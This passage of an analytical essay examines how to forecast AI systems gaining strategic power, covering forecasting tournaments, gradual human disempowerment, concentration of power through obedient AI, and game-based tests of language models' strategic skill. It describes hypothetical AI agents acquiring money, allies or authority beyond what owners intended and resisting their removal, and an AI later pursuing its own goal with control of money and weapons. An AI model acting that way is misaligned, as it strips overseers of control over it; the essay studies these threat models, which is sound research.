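The clearest success came on 5 September 2026, when AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It also reports that he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions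 covered only about four months.

These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody has shown that AI systems clearly outperform the best human teams. But the professionals' large lead disappeared in about a year, and the way it disappeared counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen now thinks speed is AI's main advantage (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

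### What better forecasts would be worth

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander roughly estimates how much further AI systems could improve at forecasting. He imagines a prediction market that gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen. He guesses, by analogy with past gains in forecasting and chess, that the best possible AI system would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. He warns that the true figure could be very different.

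An advantage of that size would be valuable to an agent that could use it thousands of times, as a trader can, but it might not decide the outcome of any one election or war. Results from the prediction market Kalshi vary enormously. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch increased a $100,000 portfolio by 6 per cent in a few months by betting on its AI system's forecasts, while one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was among the best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster could earn.

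Tournaments also leave out much of what a strategist needs to know. Their questions are mostly about what will happen, but a strategist has to predict what will happen *if* it does one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

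Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a party tends to win elections during recessions. Someone who learns that it will win should expect a weak economy, but that doesn't mean its victory would cause one. The institute is studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Good scores on causal questions would be better evidence of strategic skill than winning the Metaculus Cup.

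Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI system could gain allies by offering them something they want. Most of the legislators who voted for Moses's bills presumably thought they were getting good parks and bridges.

### Drexler's alternative: general implementation capacity

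Eric Drexler, an engineer who helped popularise the idea of nanotechnology, also thinks forecasters pay too much attention to intelligence, but he expects much faster change. In *The Platform*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, he proposes watching *general implementation capacity*, people's ability to achieve broad goals by creating and using complex systems. He divides the work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, each with its own bottlenecks.

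Suppose a country wants a new air-defence network. Design takes 6 months, development 12, production 24, and deployment and adaptation another 18, for a total of 60. If AI makes design and development ten times faster, the project still takes 43.8 months. If AI instead halves the time for production, deployment and adaptation, the project takes 39 months. So an AI system brilliant at design and development would help less than one fairly useful in factories and in training the people who run the network.

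Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Drexler expects AI to relieve bottlenecks at every stage. In AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he suggests that countries might reorganise their armed forces in years rather than decades, and perhaps in months. He calls the result *hypercapability*, the ability to develop solutions to an extraordinary range of problems and quickly deploy them at scale. He thinks of advanced AI as a resource that people direct, made up of many specialised services.

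A forecast based on strategic skill would rely on tests of how well AI agents predict people, persuade them and carry out long plans. One based on implementation capacity would track how long organisations take to turn a design into a working system, and which stage delays them. These forecasts could differ if a laboratory had an agent that beat every human strategist in simulations, and a manufacturer had a mediocre agent but could build new factories in a few weeks. A forecaster tracking strategic skill would worry about the laboratory's agent, while one tracking implementation capacity would worry more about the manufacturer and whoever directed it.

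Each forecast could miss a serious danger. Drexler's measure would miss a point of no return reached through persuasion, because implementation capacity could stay low while an AI system talked a government into giving up its safeguards. A few officials could also use AI to build weapons that nobody could resist, and a forecast based on strategic skill would miss this if that skill stayed at human level. The measures are also connected, since someone has to decide what to build. For example, New York already had engineers who could build bridges, and Moses used his strategic skill to get them to build the ones he wanted.

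Drexler recognises that hypercapability requires coherent objectives, which can be hard to find. He also doubts that any country in an AI arms race could confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. If he is right, a forecaster could see implementation capacity rising quickly and still not know who would end up in control.

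*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his picture of AI as a collection of services, arguing that his earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, neglected foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In his newsletter, Drexler now describes large language models as front ends through which people use many specialised systems. But a single general model that designs a product, negotiates with suppliers and manages production is harder to treat as only a resource, because it has much of the skill and position of a chief executive.

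### What would count against the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from very capable AI, so better benchmark scores can't refute their view. Evidence against it would have to come from what AI systems do after people start using them.

The most direct evidence against this view would be an AI agent that started with ordinary access and a small budget, gained money, allies or authority that its owners hadn't meant to give it, and kept them when people tried to take them back. A single case might only show that one company was badly run. Repeated cases at organisations that limited access and monitored their systems carefully would seriously weaken the claim that people can stop capable systems from acquiring power. Giving human teams the same access and budget would provide a useful comparison, because if they did at least as well as the agent, its success might be due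 to weak safeguards.

Rapid adoption in dangerous settings would count against a different part of the thesis. If most hospitals or power companies handed critical decisions to new AI systems within a year or two of their release, safety concerns would evidently slow adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Those systems would also have gained an important position without needing strategic skill.

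Their forecasting prediction would fail if AI systems clearly beat professional teams in several tournaments in a row. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which should make its comparison fairer. The prediction limits the human teams to simple tools, because a team that copied an AI forecaster could always match it. A clear AI win would only partly weaken the wider thesis, which depends more on what AI systems can change than on what they can predict.

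In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, partly because so much of it is classified. Armies could therefore adopt AI strategists quickly and win wars with them without contradicting the paper. But forecasters looking for a point of no return can't exclude military AI, because Kokotajlo thought war was one of the areas where AI might become decisive before it transformed the economy.

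## The view that influence can pass to AI systems that do not seek it

Narayanan and Kapoor count on companies, regulators and courts to stop AI systems from acquiring power. But institutions like these might give AI systems power that the systems never sought. A bank could let an AI system approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and a ministry could let one draft regulations because it works faster. If enough organisations made such choices, people could lose control of events even though no AI system was any good at strategy, and a forecaster who tracked only strategic skill would miss it.

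Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human influence could disappear permanently without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt to seize power. The process is gradual only compared with scenarios of sudden takeover. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, it might not take many years.

### Why institutions serve people

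People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. They also do the work that keeps all three going, which gives companies and governments a reason to look after them even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on human work is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Because people have money to spend, cafés sell coffee that people like, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. If AI eventually did nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply than people, wages would no longer give most people influence over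 what the economy produces.

Influence could pass to AI systems without any company intending it. A company that checked all its AI systems' decisions would be slower than a rival that didn't, and investors would favour the rival. Companies can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Good pay might therefore be weak evidence that people's position is secure.

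Culture has also depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on. Ideologies that ruined their communities tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such ideas in circulation after those communities are gone. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the episode shows that a character can spread from one AI model to another without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence that harmful ideas could outlast the people they harm, because people did much of the spreading.

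Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives those people some leverage. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that lives off income tax has a reason to educate its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly off oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a country's existing institutions evidently matter too. But even an oil-rich dictator needs people to guard the palace, and a government with AI soldiers and police might not.

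### Why the losses could reinforce one another

A democratic government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The payments would be safe only as long as the government continued to act in their interests. Companies that profited from automation could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win policies that let them automate more.

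Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the spending in an economy of $100 trillion. If the economy grows to $1,000 trillion and people's spending doubles to $180 trillion, they are twice as rich but direct only 18 per cent of the total. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford food.

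Relative disempowerment is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, since people could live well without deciding where civilisation goes. Because this disempowerment is relative, Kokotajlo's point of no return could also pass while growth and living standards looked excellent.

### AI that adds to a few people's power

Power could also pass from most people to a small group that controls AI systems, with the systems doing only what their operators tell them. This could happen in four steps:

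1. AI systems take over work that used to require people.
2. Workers, soldiers and officials lose the leverage they had from being able to refuse.
3. Income and command go to whoever owns or controls the AI systems. This is a much smaller group, because far fewer people own substantial capital than can work.
4. The group uses its money, weapons or influence over opinion to gain political power.

A company or country with a runaway lead in AI research could go through these steps faster, but the steps don't require such a lead. It also doesn't matter much whether AI laboratories, chip makers or other businesses make the most money, since the owners of capital gain in each case.

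The sociologist Michael Mann divides the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a rich businessman funds a politician, but not always easily, and a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. The fourth step is therefore less certain than the others. Baldwin doubted that political power was fungible for the same reasons. Governments can also use political power to spread the other kinds more widely, for example by taxing the rich.

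The loss of leverage is easiest to see in a seizure of power. If an illegal order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, all ten will comply only about 11 per cent of the time. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the chance of full compliance rises to 64 per cent. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, which is why scholars model coups as coordination games, but a leader with fewer people to win over still has an easier task. AI systems that obeyed the law rather than just their operator would partly restore the obstacle, as would a rule that several people must approve any major action.

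Power can become concentrated with or without a plan. Politicians might spend ten years deliberately turning a democracy into a dictatorship. A few companies might gain enormous influence over public opinion without planning to, because they released persuasive AI before anyone had defences against it and none of them dared to hold back while the others went ahead.

People who plan to seize power can supply the strategy themselves. A politician with Robert Moses's skill would need only competent, obedient AI systems, so testing the systems' strategic skill would reveal little about the danger.

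### Governments that delegate strategy

National leaders might hand over strategy to AI as well. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines governments competing for advantage under the guidance of AI models, mostly against other governments that do the same. He thinks leaders may be too arrogant and too unsure of the results to ever give up all their decisions. But he also points to evidence of what he calls "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model make judgements they would find tiring to make themselves.

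Mazarr gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and then asked them to discuss the lessons. The exercises suggested a future in which AI systems trade dozens of moves a day as they look for an advantage. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could get drawn into a spiral towards conflict. Mazarr admits that the evidence is anecdotal, because he ran a fairly small number of scenarios with a few models. The exercises also provide little evidence about how leaders would behave, since they tested models rather than governments.

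The danger he describes comes largely from speed. If each side makes 24 moves a day and ministers review them every morning, some of those moves will be nearly a day old, and the other side will have responded many times. Ministers would keep the legal authority to overrule their models, but they might be afraid to use it because their own side would have to slow down while its rivals carried on. In Morriss's terms, they would keep an ability but lose some of their ableness.

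Unlike the bank's loan system, these models use strategic skill, but they don't have to be better at strategy than people. They gain influence because leaders give them the job and then find it hard to take back.

### Would people notice in time?

One objection is that people would see what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that stories of gradual loss include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest, change their minds and act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take control might start a major political conflict long before any AI system could take control. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity.

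*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual loss of influence would give people time to respond, which a coup or a sudden AI takeover might not. They could study the loss as it happened and use AI to help reverse it, and they would have stronger reasons to act as their situation got worse.

However, people would become less able to resist as automation spread. A strike, for example, loses almost all its power when the strikers' share of the work falls from most of it to a twentieth. People who noticed the problem would also have to agree on a response. A country that limited automation could fall behind others that didn't, and rivals who would all gain from a truce might still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Much therefore depends on whether the backlash comes early. Jedlička gives good reasons to think it could, but not that it would succeed. Protests might even lead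 a government that felt threatened to automate its police sooner.

The history of the British monarchy offers some support to each side. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Formal power can evidently outlast real power by centuries. But people noticed when the kings were losing power. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way with less resistance, perhaps because they remembered these examples. If people lost control to AI in a similar way, forecasters would see open struggles long before the loss was complete.

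### Would AI systems defend their users?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that everyone would lose power if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they pursued what people wanted from them. Even without wages, some people would still own companies and shares, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax any surplus. Culture would still have to appeal to people, because they would have the money to pay for it.

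If alignment were solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and it is hard to see why they would let themselves lose it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that all people losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

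One reply is that shares protect their owners only while a government enforces property rights. Another is that people who live entirely off investments can't earn back what they lose, as workers can. Competition also doesn't always keep earnings down to costs. Some companies make a profit, reinvest it and grow, and AI-run companies might do the same. Finally, culture shapes what people want to buy, so AI systems that produced most of it would influence the demand that was supposed to keep them in check.

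It is also unclear whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they served the institution, elected politicians might end up approving whatever the systems produced. If they obeyed the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. Truthful advice also helps only leaders who listen to it, and Gooen noted that many already do not.

These replies show that ownership and good advice may not be enough, but they don't show that the people at the top would lose power along with everyone else. Those people would have the motive and the means to protect themselves. The objection is much less comforting for the rest of humanity, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become extremely concentrated.

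It also describes a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss, set in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully represent their users either. Customers choose systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful systems lose ground, partly because they use AI less and start fewer AI companies. This partial misalignment might not last, since people could set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment.

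Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that would argue faithfully for people's interests and keep up with the competition. The two sides partly agree on a remedy, but disagree about whether most people would get such a delegate and whether it would be enough.

### Whose strategic power?

People lose strategic power when they can no longer get the laws, goods and leaders they want. The concept of strategic power covers this loss, so forecasters can accept the argument for gradual disempowerment without abandoning it. But the argument is a reason to look for danger beyond a single, highly skilled AI agent.

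People can lose power without an AI agent, or anyone else, gaining it. When a small group controls the AI systems, that group gains power. But thousands of separate systems, each following its own instructions, might also set prices, screen job applicants and draft rules, and together determine how people live. These systems would heavily influence outcomes but have very little strategic power, because none of them would be steering society towards a goal. A forecaster who measured only the most capable AI agents could therefore miss a collapse in people's own power.

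Weinstein-Raun's milestone might not give enough warning either, even though it takes into account an agent's situation as well as its skill. It is reached only when agents outdo the best groups of people, and institutions could give away control long before such agents exist.

Skill could still become important later. If companies and governments had already put AI systems in charge of money, weapons and communications, a system that then began to pursue its own goal would start with the kind of power that Moses spent decades building.

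## Whether strategic skill carries over between domains

Forecasters can call strategic power "general-purpose" only if much of the skill behind it carries over between domains. Suppose a company's AI system became very good at beating rivals in auctions and later began to pursue a goal of its own. The system might be a danger only to other bidders unless its skill at auctions also helped it win allies, mislead regulators or plan over several years.

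Two kinds of result would suggest that strategic skill carries over between domains. One is that systems that do better at one strategic task, such as bluffing, usually do better at different ones, such as negotiating. The other is that training a system on one task makes it better at tasks it has never practised. Training results are stronger evidence, since newer systems may do better at everything simply because developers gave them more training of every kind.

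Forecasters also need to know whether scores on strategic tasks reveal anything that a general leaderboard doesn't.

### Fifty card games that no model had seen

Chess and poker are poor tests of whether skill carries over, because language models' training data contains so much about them. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that invents two-player betting games. In one of these games, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. Each King lowers its holder's final score by three points. A model has to work out from the rulebook what a good hand is, what its opponent probably holds and how the later rounds will affect an early bet.

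Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 varied games and had twelve language models play one another in more than 40,000 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, played in September. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither model gained from the better seat.

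They then gave each model a strength, in chips per game, chosen so that the differences between strengths fitted the results as closely as possible:

expected margin of A over B = strength of A − strength of B

GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.72, and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. Astra should therefore have beaten Llama by about 3.28 chips per game, and it won by 3.20. The order among the top four models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

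A model that was strong in one game was usually strong in others. The differences between models consist of a stable part, which is the same in every game, and a part that changes from game to game. The changing part was about 0.34 times as large as the stable part, so the stable part made up about 75 per cent of the total. Without Llama, which lost heavily in almost every game, the ratio was 0.65 and the stable part made up about 61 per cent, but this ratio is very uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 1.31).

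### Looking for a common factor

Researchers often use factor analysis to find out whether many scores reflect a few underlying traits. They start with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each task. If the systems that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, a single number for each system can reproduce much of the table:

score = average for the task + (system's factor × task's loading) + remainder

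A task's loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. Researchers choose the factors and loadings that leave the smallest remainder, then calculate how much of the variation the factor explains. They also have to compare this share with what chance would produce, because some factor will fit best even in a table of random numbers.

In the 50 card games, the leading factor explained 38 per cent of the variation. In simulated tables with no common factor, the leading factor explained more than 33 per cent only one time in twenty, so the result is unlikely to be chance. Shadarevian and colleagues had already subtracted each model's average, which removes most of what a forecaster would mean by general skill, so the 38 per cent is not the share of strategic skill that is general.

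The factor describes a difference between games. In some, strong models beat weak ones by much more than usual. These were mostly games in which the best action depended on what would happen later in the deal. When Shadarevian and colleagues divided the games into thirds by the strength of this dependence, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the lowest third, 3.0 in the middle and 5.0 in the highest. Some of the widening came from higher stakes. On the eight hardest games, the gap in chips was 1.7 times the overall gap, but 1.35 times after adjusting for the size of the payoffs.

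This fits Weinstein-Raun's view that planning is a large part of strategic skill. But a deal lasts only a few moves, whereas he had in mind plans that take years.

### Is it more than general ability?

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested whether the ranking held in other games. Its rank correlation with results was 0.96 on ten new betting games and 0.83 on ten generated card games without betting. They then built six games of other kinds: three more card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for these games individually, and the correlation for all six combined was 0.95.

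The market and the negotiation are the most interesting of these because both players can gain. A model that was good only at zero-sum contests would have no particular advantage in either.

Ten models played the six games, and the better ones were mostly also the ones that people prefer for ordinary questions. To separate strategic skill from general ability, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers is better. They calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models with the same score on a third:

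partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here 1 is strength in the original card games, 2 is strength in the new games and 3 is the LMArena score. If both kinds of strength had a correlation of 0.8 with LMArena, for example, a correlation of 0.95 between them would give a partial correlation of (0.95 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.86. The actual partial correlation was 0.90, so strength in the card games helped predict strength in the new games even after accounting for LMArena scores.

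This is the best evidence so far that language models have a strategic skill distinct from general ability, but it covers only ten models, and the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also a rough measure of general ability, since people may vote for a friendly answer over a clever one. Controlling for it therefore removes only part of the effect of general ability, and some of the remaining 0.90 may still reflect that ability.

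The third weakness is that the same program generated all the games and their rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. A model that reads long instructions carefully will do better in every game, whether or not it is a good strategist. Controlling for rulebook length removed more than half of Llama's apparent difficulty with games that have many possible situations. A common factor might therefore partly reflect careful reading, which helps a strategist but is not the same as strategic skill.

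### How selection changes the figures

The size of any correlation between domains depends on which models the researchers include. Llama 3.3 70B is far weaker than GPT-6 Astra at almost everything, so any sensible test will rank them the same way, and comparing such unequal models makes skill look general. Forecasters will usually care more about the leading models, and the ranking of the top six in the hardest games is too uncertain to show much about which model is best at what.

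The effect can be large. If skill and success have a correlation *r* in a whole population, and selection reduces the spread of skill to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation among those selected is roughly

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

A correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35 when the spread in skill is halved. It falls because the people or systems that remain are more alike, even though skill is as valuable as before.

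The same problem affects comparisons of human leaders. Generals and chief executives have come through many rounds of promotion, so differences in ability among them may predict little even if ability helped all of them get there. Famous cases can mislead in the opposite direction. Anyone who studied only Robert Moses and people like him would find that skills in drafting laws, persuading legislators and running large organisations go together. They would have left out officials who had just one of these skills, and people who had all of them but never got a position where they could use them.

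### Knowing the game and knowing the opponent

A model can understand a game perfectly and still misjudge its opponent. One of the 50 games used a Jack, a Queen and a King, and both players knew who held the Queen. If the other player bet, the holder of the Queen had to guess whether that player held the King or was bluffing with the Jack. Against a perfect opponent, a player with the Jack should bluff nine times in thirteen.

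GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama. But Llama always called with the Queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra scored almost a full chip below the average model in this game, although it came first overall. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same analysis but folded the Queen when an opponent bet, which turned out to be right because the other models almost never bluffed.

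Shadarevian and colleagues had language models write complete strategies as small programs and let other models play against them. The better models responded almost as well as possible when they were told how the opponent would play. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best), GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 when it didn't know the program and about 1 when it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.71 to about 1, while Llama scored 0.53 either way.

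A single deal gives a player little chance to learn about its opponent, so the card games barely test the ability to model particular opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents that followed patterns. They compared four models with 411 people who had played the same opponents in an earlier experiment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won more often than the average person, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth model, OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

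To explain the difference, the researchers used an AI system to search for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked how often one move followed another. Suppose an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors. Counting each move doesn't help, because each comes up a third of the time, but a player who tracks which move follows which can predict every move after the first few rounds.

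The programs are only hypotheses about how people and models choose, and expert players might keep track of more than the average person does. Even so, the result shows how quickly such skill can change, since GPT-4 did worse than people in a similar but shorter test from 2024 that Wang and colleagues cite.

All the players had trouble with opponents that were also looking for patterns. To beat such an opponent, a player has to predict what it expects and then do something else. Politicians and generals regularly face opponents like this, so success against fixed patterns covers only the easier part of the problem.

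### Diplomacy, with and without talking

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to politics. Seven players compete for territory, and they can make alliances in private, and break them, before everyone submits orders for their armies and fleets. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play the whole game, including the negotiations, without special training.

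In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Its score depended on how long it survived, how many supply centres (the places that support armies and fleets) it held at the end and, if it won, how early. Larger models generally did better. Scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), so general ability accounted for about 42 per cent (0.65²) of the variation in scores. The rest might include a distinct strategic skill, but also luck, since results vary widely between games and each model played only 20.

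Results from two of the best models, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, suggest that skill at moving armies and skill at diplomacy can conflict. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the players couldn't negotiate, but by only 0.65 points when they could, and that smaller lead could easily be chance. In the games with negotiation, o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the change in the lead might be partly chance.

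Meta's Cicero, an earlier system, raises a similar doubt about what success at Diplomacy measures. It combined a small language model with planning algorithms and reached human level in 2022. Later analysis, cited by Duffy and colleagues, attributed this mostly to superior tactics and much less to communication. A system can therefore win a game that calls for many skills while being ordinary at some of them, so a forecaster would have to test its persuasiveness separately.

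Prompts also had a large effect on results. Many models wasted turns by leaving their units where they were. With more aggressive prompts, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France instead of three in ten. The model itself was the same, so a low score may only reflect a poor prompt. This makes it hard to compare models across games, because a prompt that brings out one model's skill in one game may not help another model or work in another game.

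Some apparently general skill might also be a matter of style. Duffy and colleagues cite experiments by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, who found that families of models have characteristic ways of playing, which they called strategic fingerprints. A habit of attacking early could raise a model's scores together in several games that reward aggression, but make it do badly in a game that rewards patience. In Diplomacy, some models kept their usual style against similar opponents but changed it sharply against stronger ones.

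### Cooperation is a separate problem

Most of the tasks so far have been contests, but few people gain much power without partners. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of many studies that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly. The models are willing to help another player even at some loss or risk to themselves, but they are bad at making choices that fit together with the other player's.

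In a classic coordination game, two players want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. People who play repeatedly usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate, but it didn't use that prediction and kept choosing its own favourite. It did better when researchers had it write down a prediction of the other player's move before choosing its own.

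Skill at working with others can depend on the kind of problem, as two cooperative games show. In *Overcooked*, players prepare meals in a shared kitchen where everyone can see everything. Language models sometimes matched or beat agents trained specially for the game. In *Hanabi*, each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and has to work out what a partner means by a hint. Specially trained agents had nearly perfect scores, while the best language model reached only about half the maximum, even with extra steps that made it reason about its partner and check its plans. Without those steps, it made fatal mistakes in every game.

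However, the specially trained agents did much worse with partners they hadn't met in training, while the language models did about as well as before. Working with strangers is also a kind of carry-over, and it matters more to a strategist than perfect play with a familiar partner.

van Duijn and colleagues also report that larger models are not reliably better at social strategy, and that longer reasoning sometimes makes them worse at working out what other people believe. If that were still true, forecasters couldn't assume that a model's strategic skill would keep up with its general ability. But most of the coordination studies used models no newer than OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The tournament of card games found that newer models were mostly stronger and that more thinking time helped, though the gain was clear for only one of the four families of models tested. The older results are still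 good evidence that winning contests and coordinating with partners can come apart. They are poor evidence about how well today's best models coordinate.

### Does training in one game help in others?

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train strategic skill directly, using two conversation games. In the cooperative game, a speaker names features of a secret object, one at a time, until a listener picks it out from a list. A good speaker chooses the feature that best narrows the listener's options. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to work out what the word is before being led into saying it.

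The models first learned from examples and then from rewards for playing well. Ordinary reward-based training improves a player's choices as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. Foresight Optimization adds a correction for how changes in the player's strategy will affect what the opponent learns, and how that will affect the player in turn. This correction favors moves that will still work after the opponent has adapted.

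The researchers then tested two fairly small models on seven other games they had not used in training. The table shows the scores before and after training with Foresight Optimization on both conversation games.

| Game | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen3 14B, before | Qwen3 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 78.3 | 80.5 | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| Bar | 66.0 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 52.3 |
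| Dollar | 51.4 | 64.6 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| Diner | 69.6 | 98.4 | 13.1 | 32.7 |
| Auction | 28.9 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Battle | 12.9 | 32.9 | 82.7 | 87.3 |
| Pirate | 53.7 | 58.1 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Average | 51.5 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 64.3 |

Both models improved on average, by about nine and seven points. (The paper lists Qwen's average before training as 51.49, but the seven scores average 57.7. Using the listed figure would nearly double Qwen's gain.) Nearly half of each model's total gain came from the Diner game, in which several people split a restaurant bill and each decides how expensive a meal to order. Llama became much worse at the Auction game after every kind of training the researchers tried.

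Practice at any game might have helped the models follow rules and format their answers correctly. To check this, the researchers also trained them on examples from two guessing games, Twenty Questions and one about cities, which require reasoning but little thought about what an opponent will do. For Llama, this raised the average score by two to four points, compared with about six for examples from the two strategic games together. For Qwen, the guessing games lowered the average by more than two points, while the strategic games raised it by about three. Foresight Optimization then added about three more points for each model.

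This supports the idea that the models learned something about strategy that they could use elsewhere, but the effect is modest and comes from small models playing short text games. Llama also got worse at bidding, which is a reason not to assume that strategic training will help everywhere. The study didn't establish why Llama's scores fell, but a habit of considering the other player's interests, for instance, might help when sharing a bill and hurt in an auction.

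No study has yet trained a leading model in several kinds of contest and then tested it on something quite different, such as a long negotiation with experienced people. Without such a test, the evidence on training at the frontier is mostly indirect. Developers train each new model on many tasks at once, and its strategic scores usually go up, but outsiders can't tell which training was responsible.

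### From games to the world

Even a skill that carries over perfectly between games might not carry over to politics or business. In the card games, the program gave each model a list of legal moves, and Duffy and colleagues did the same in Diplomacy. Much of Moses's skill lay in finding moves that nobody had listed, such as drafting his own bills, which was more like changing the rules than playing well under them.

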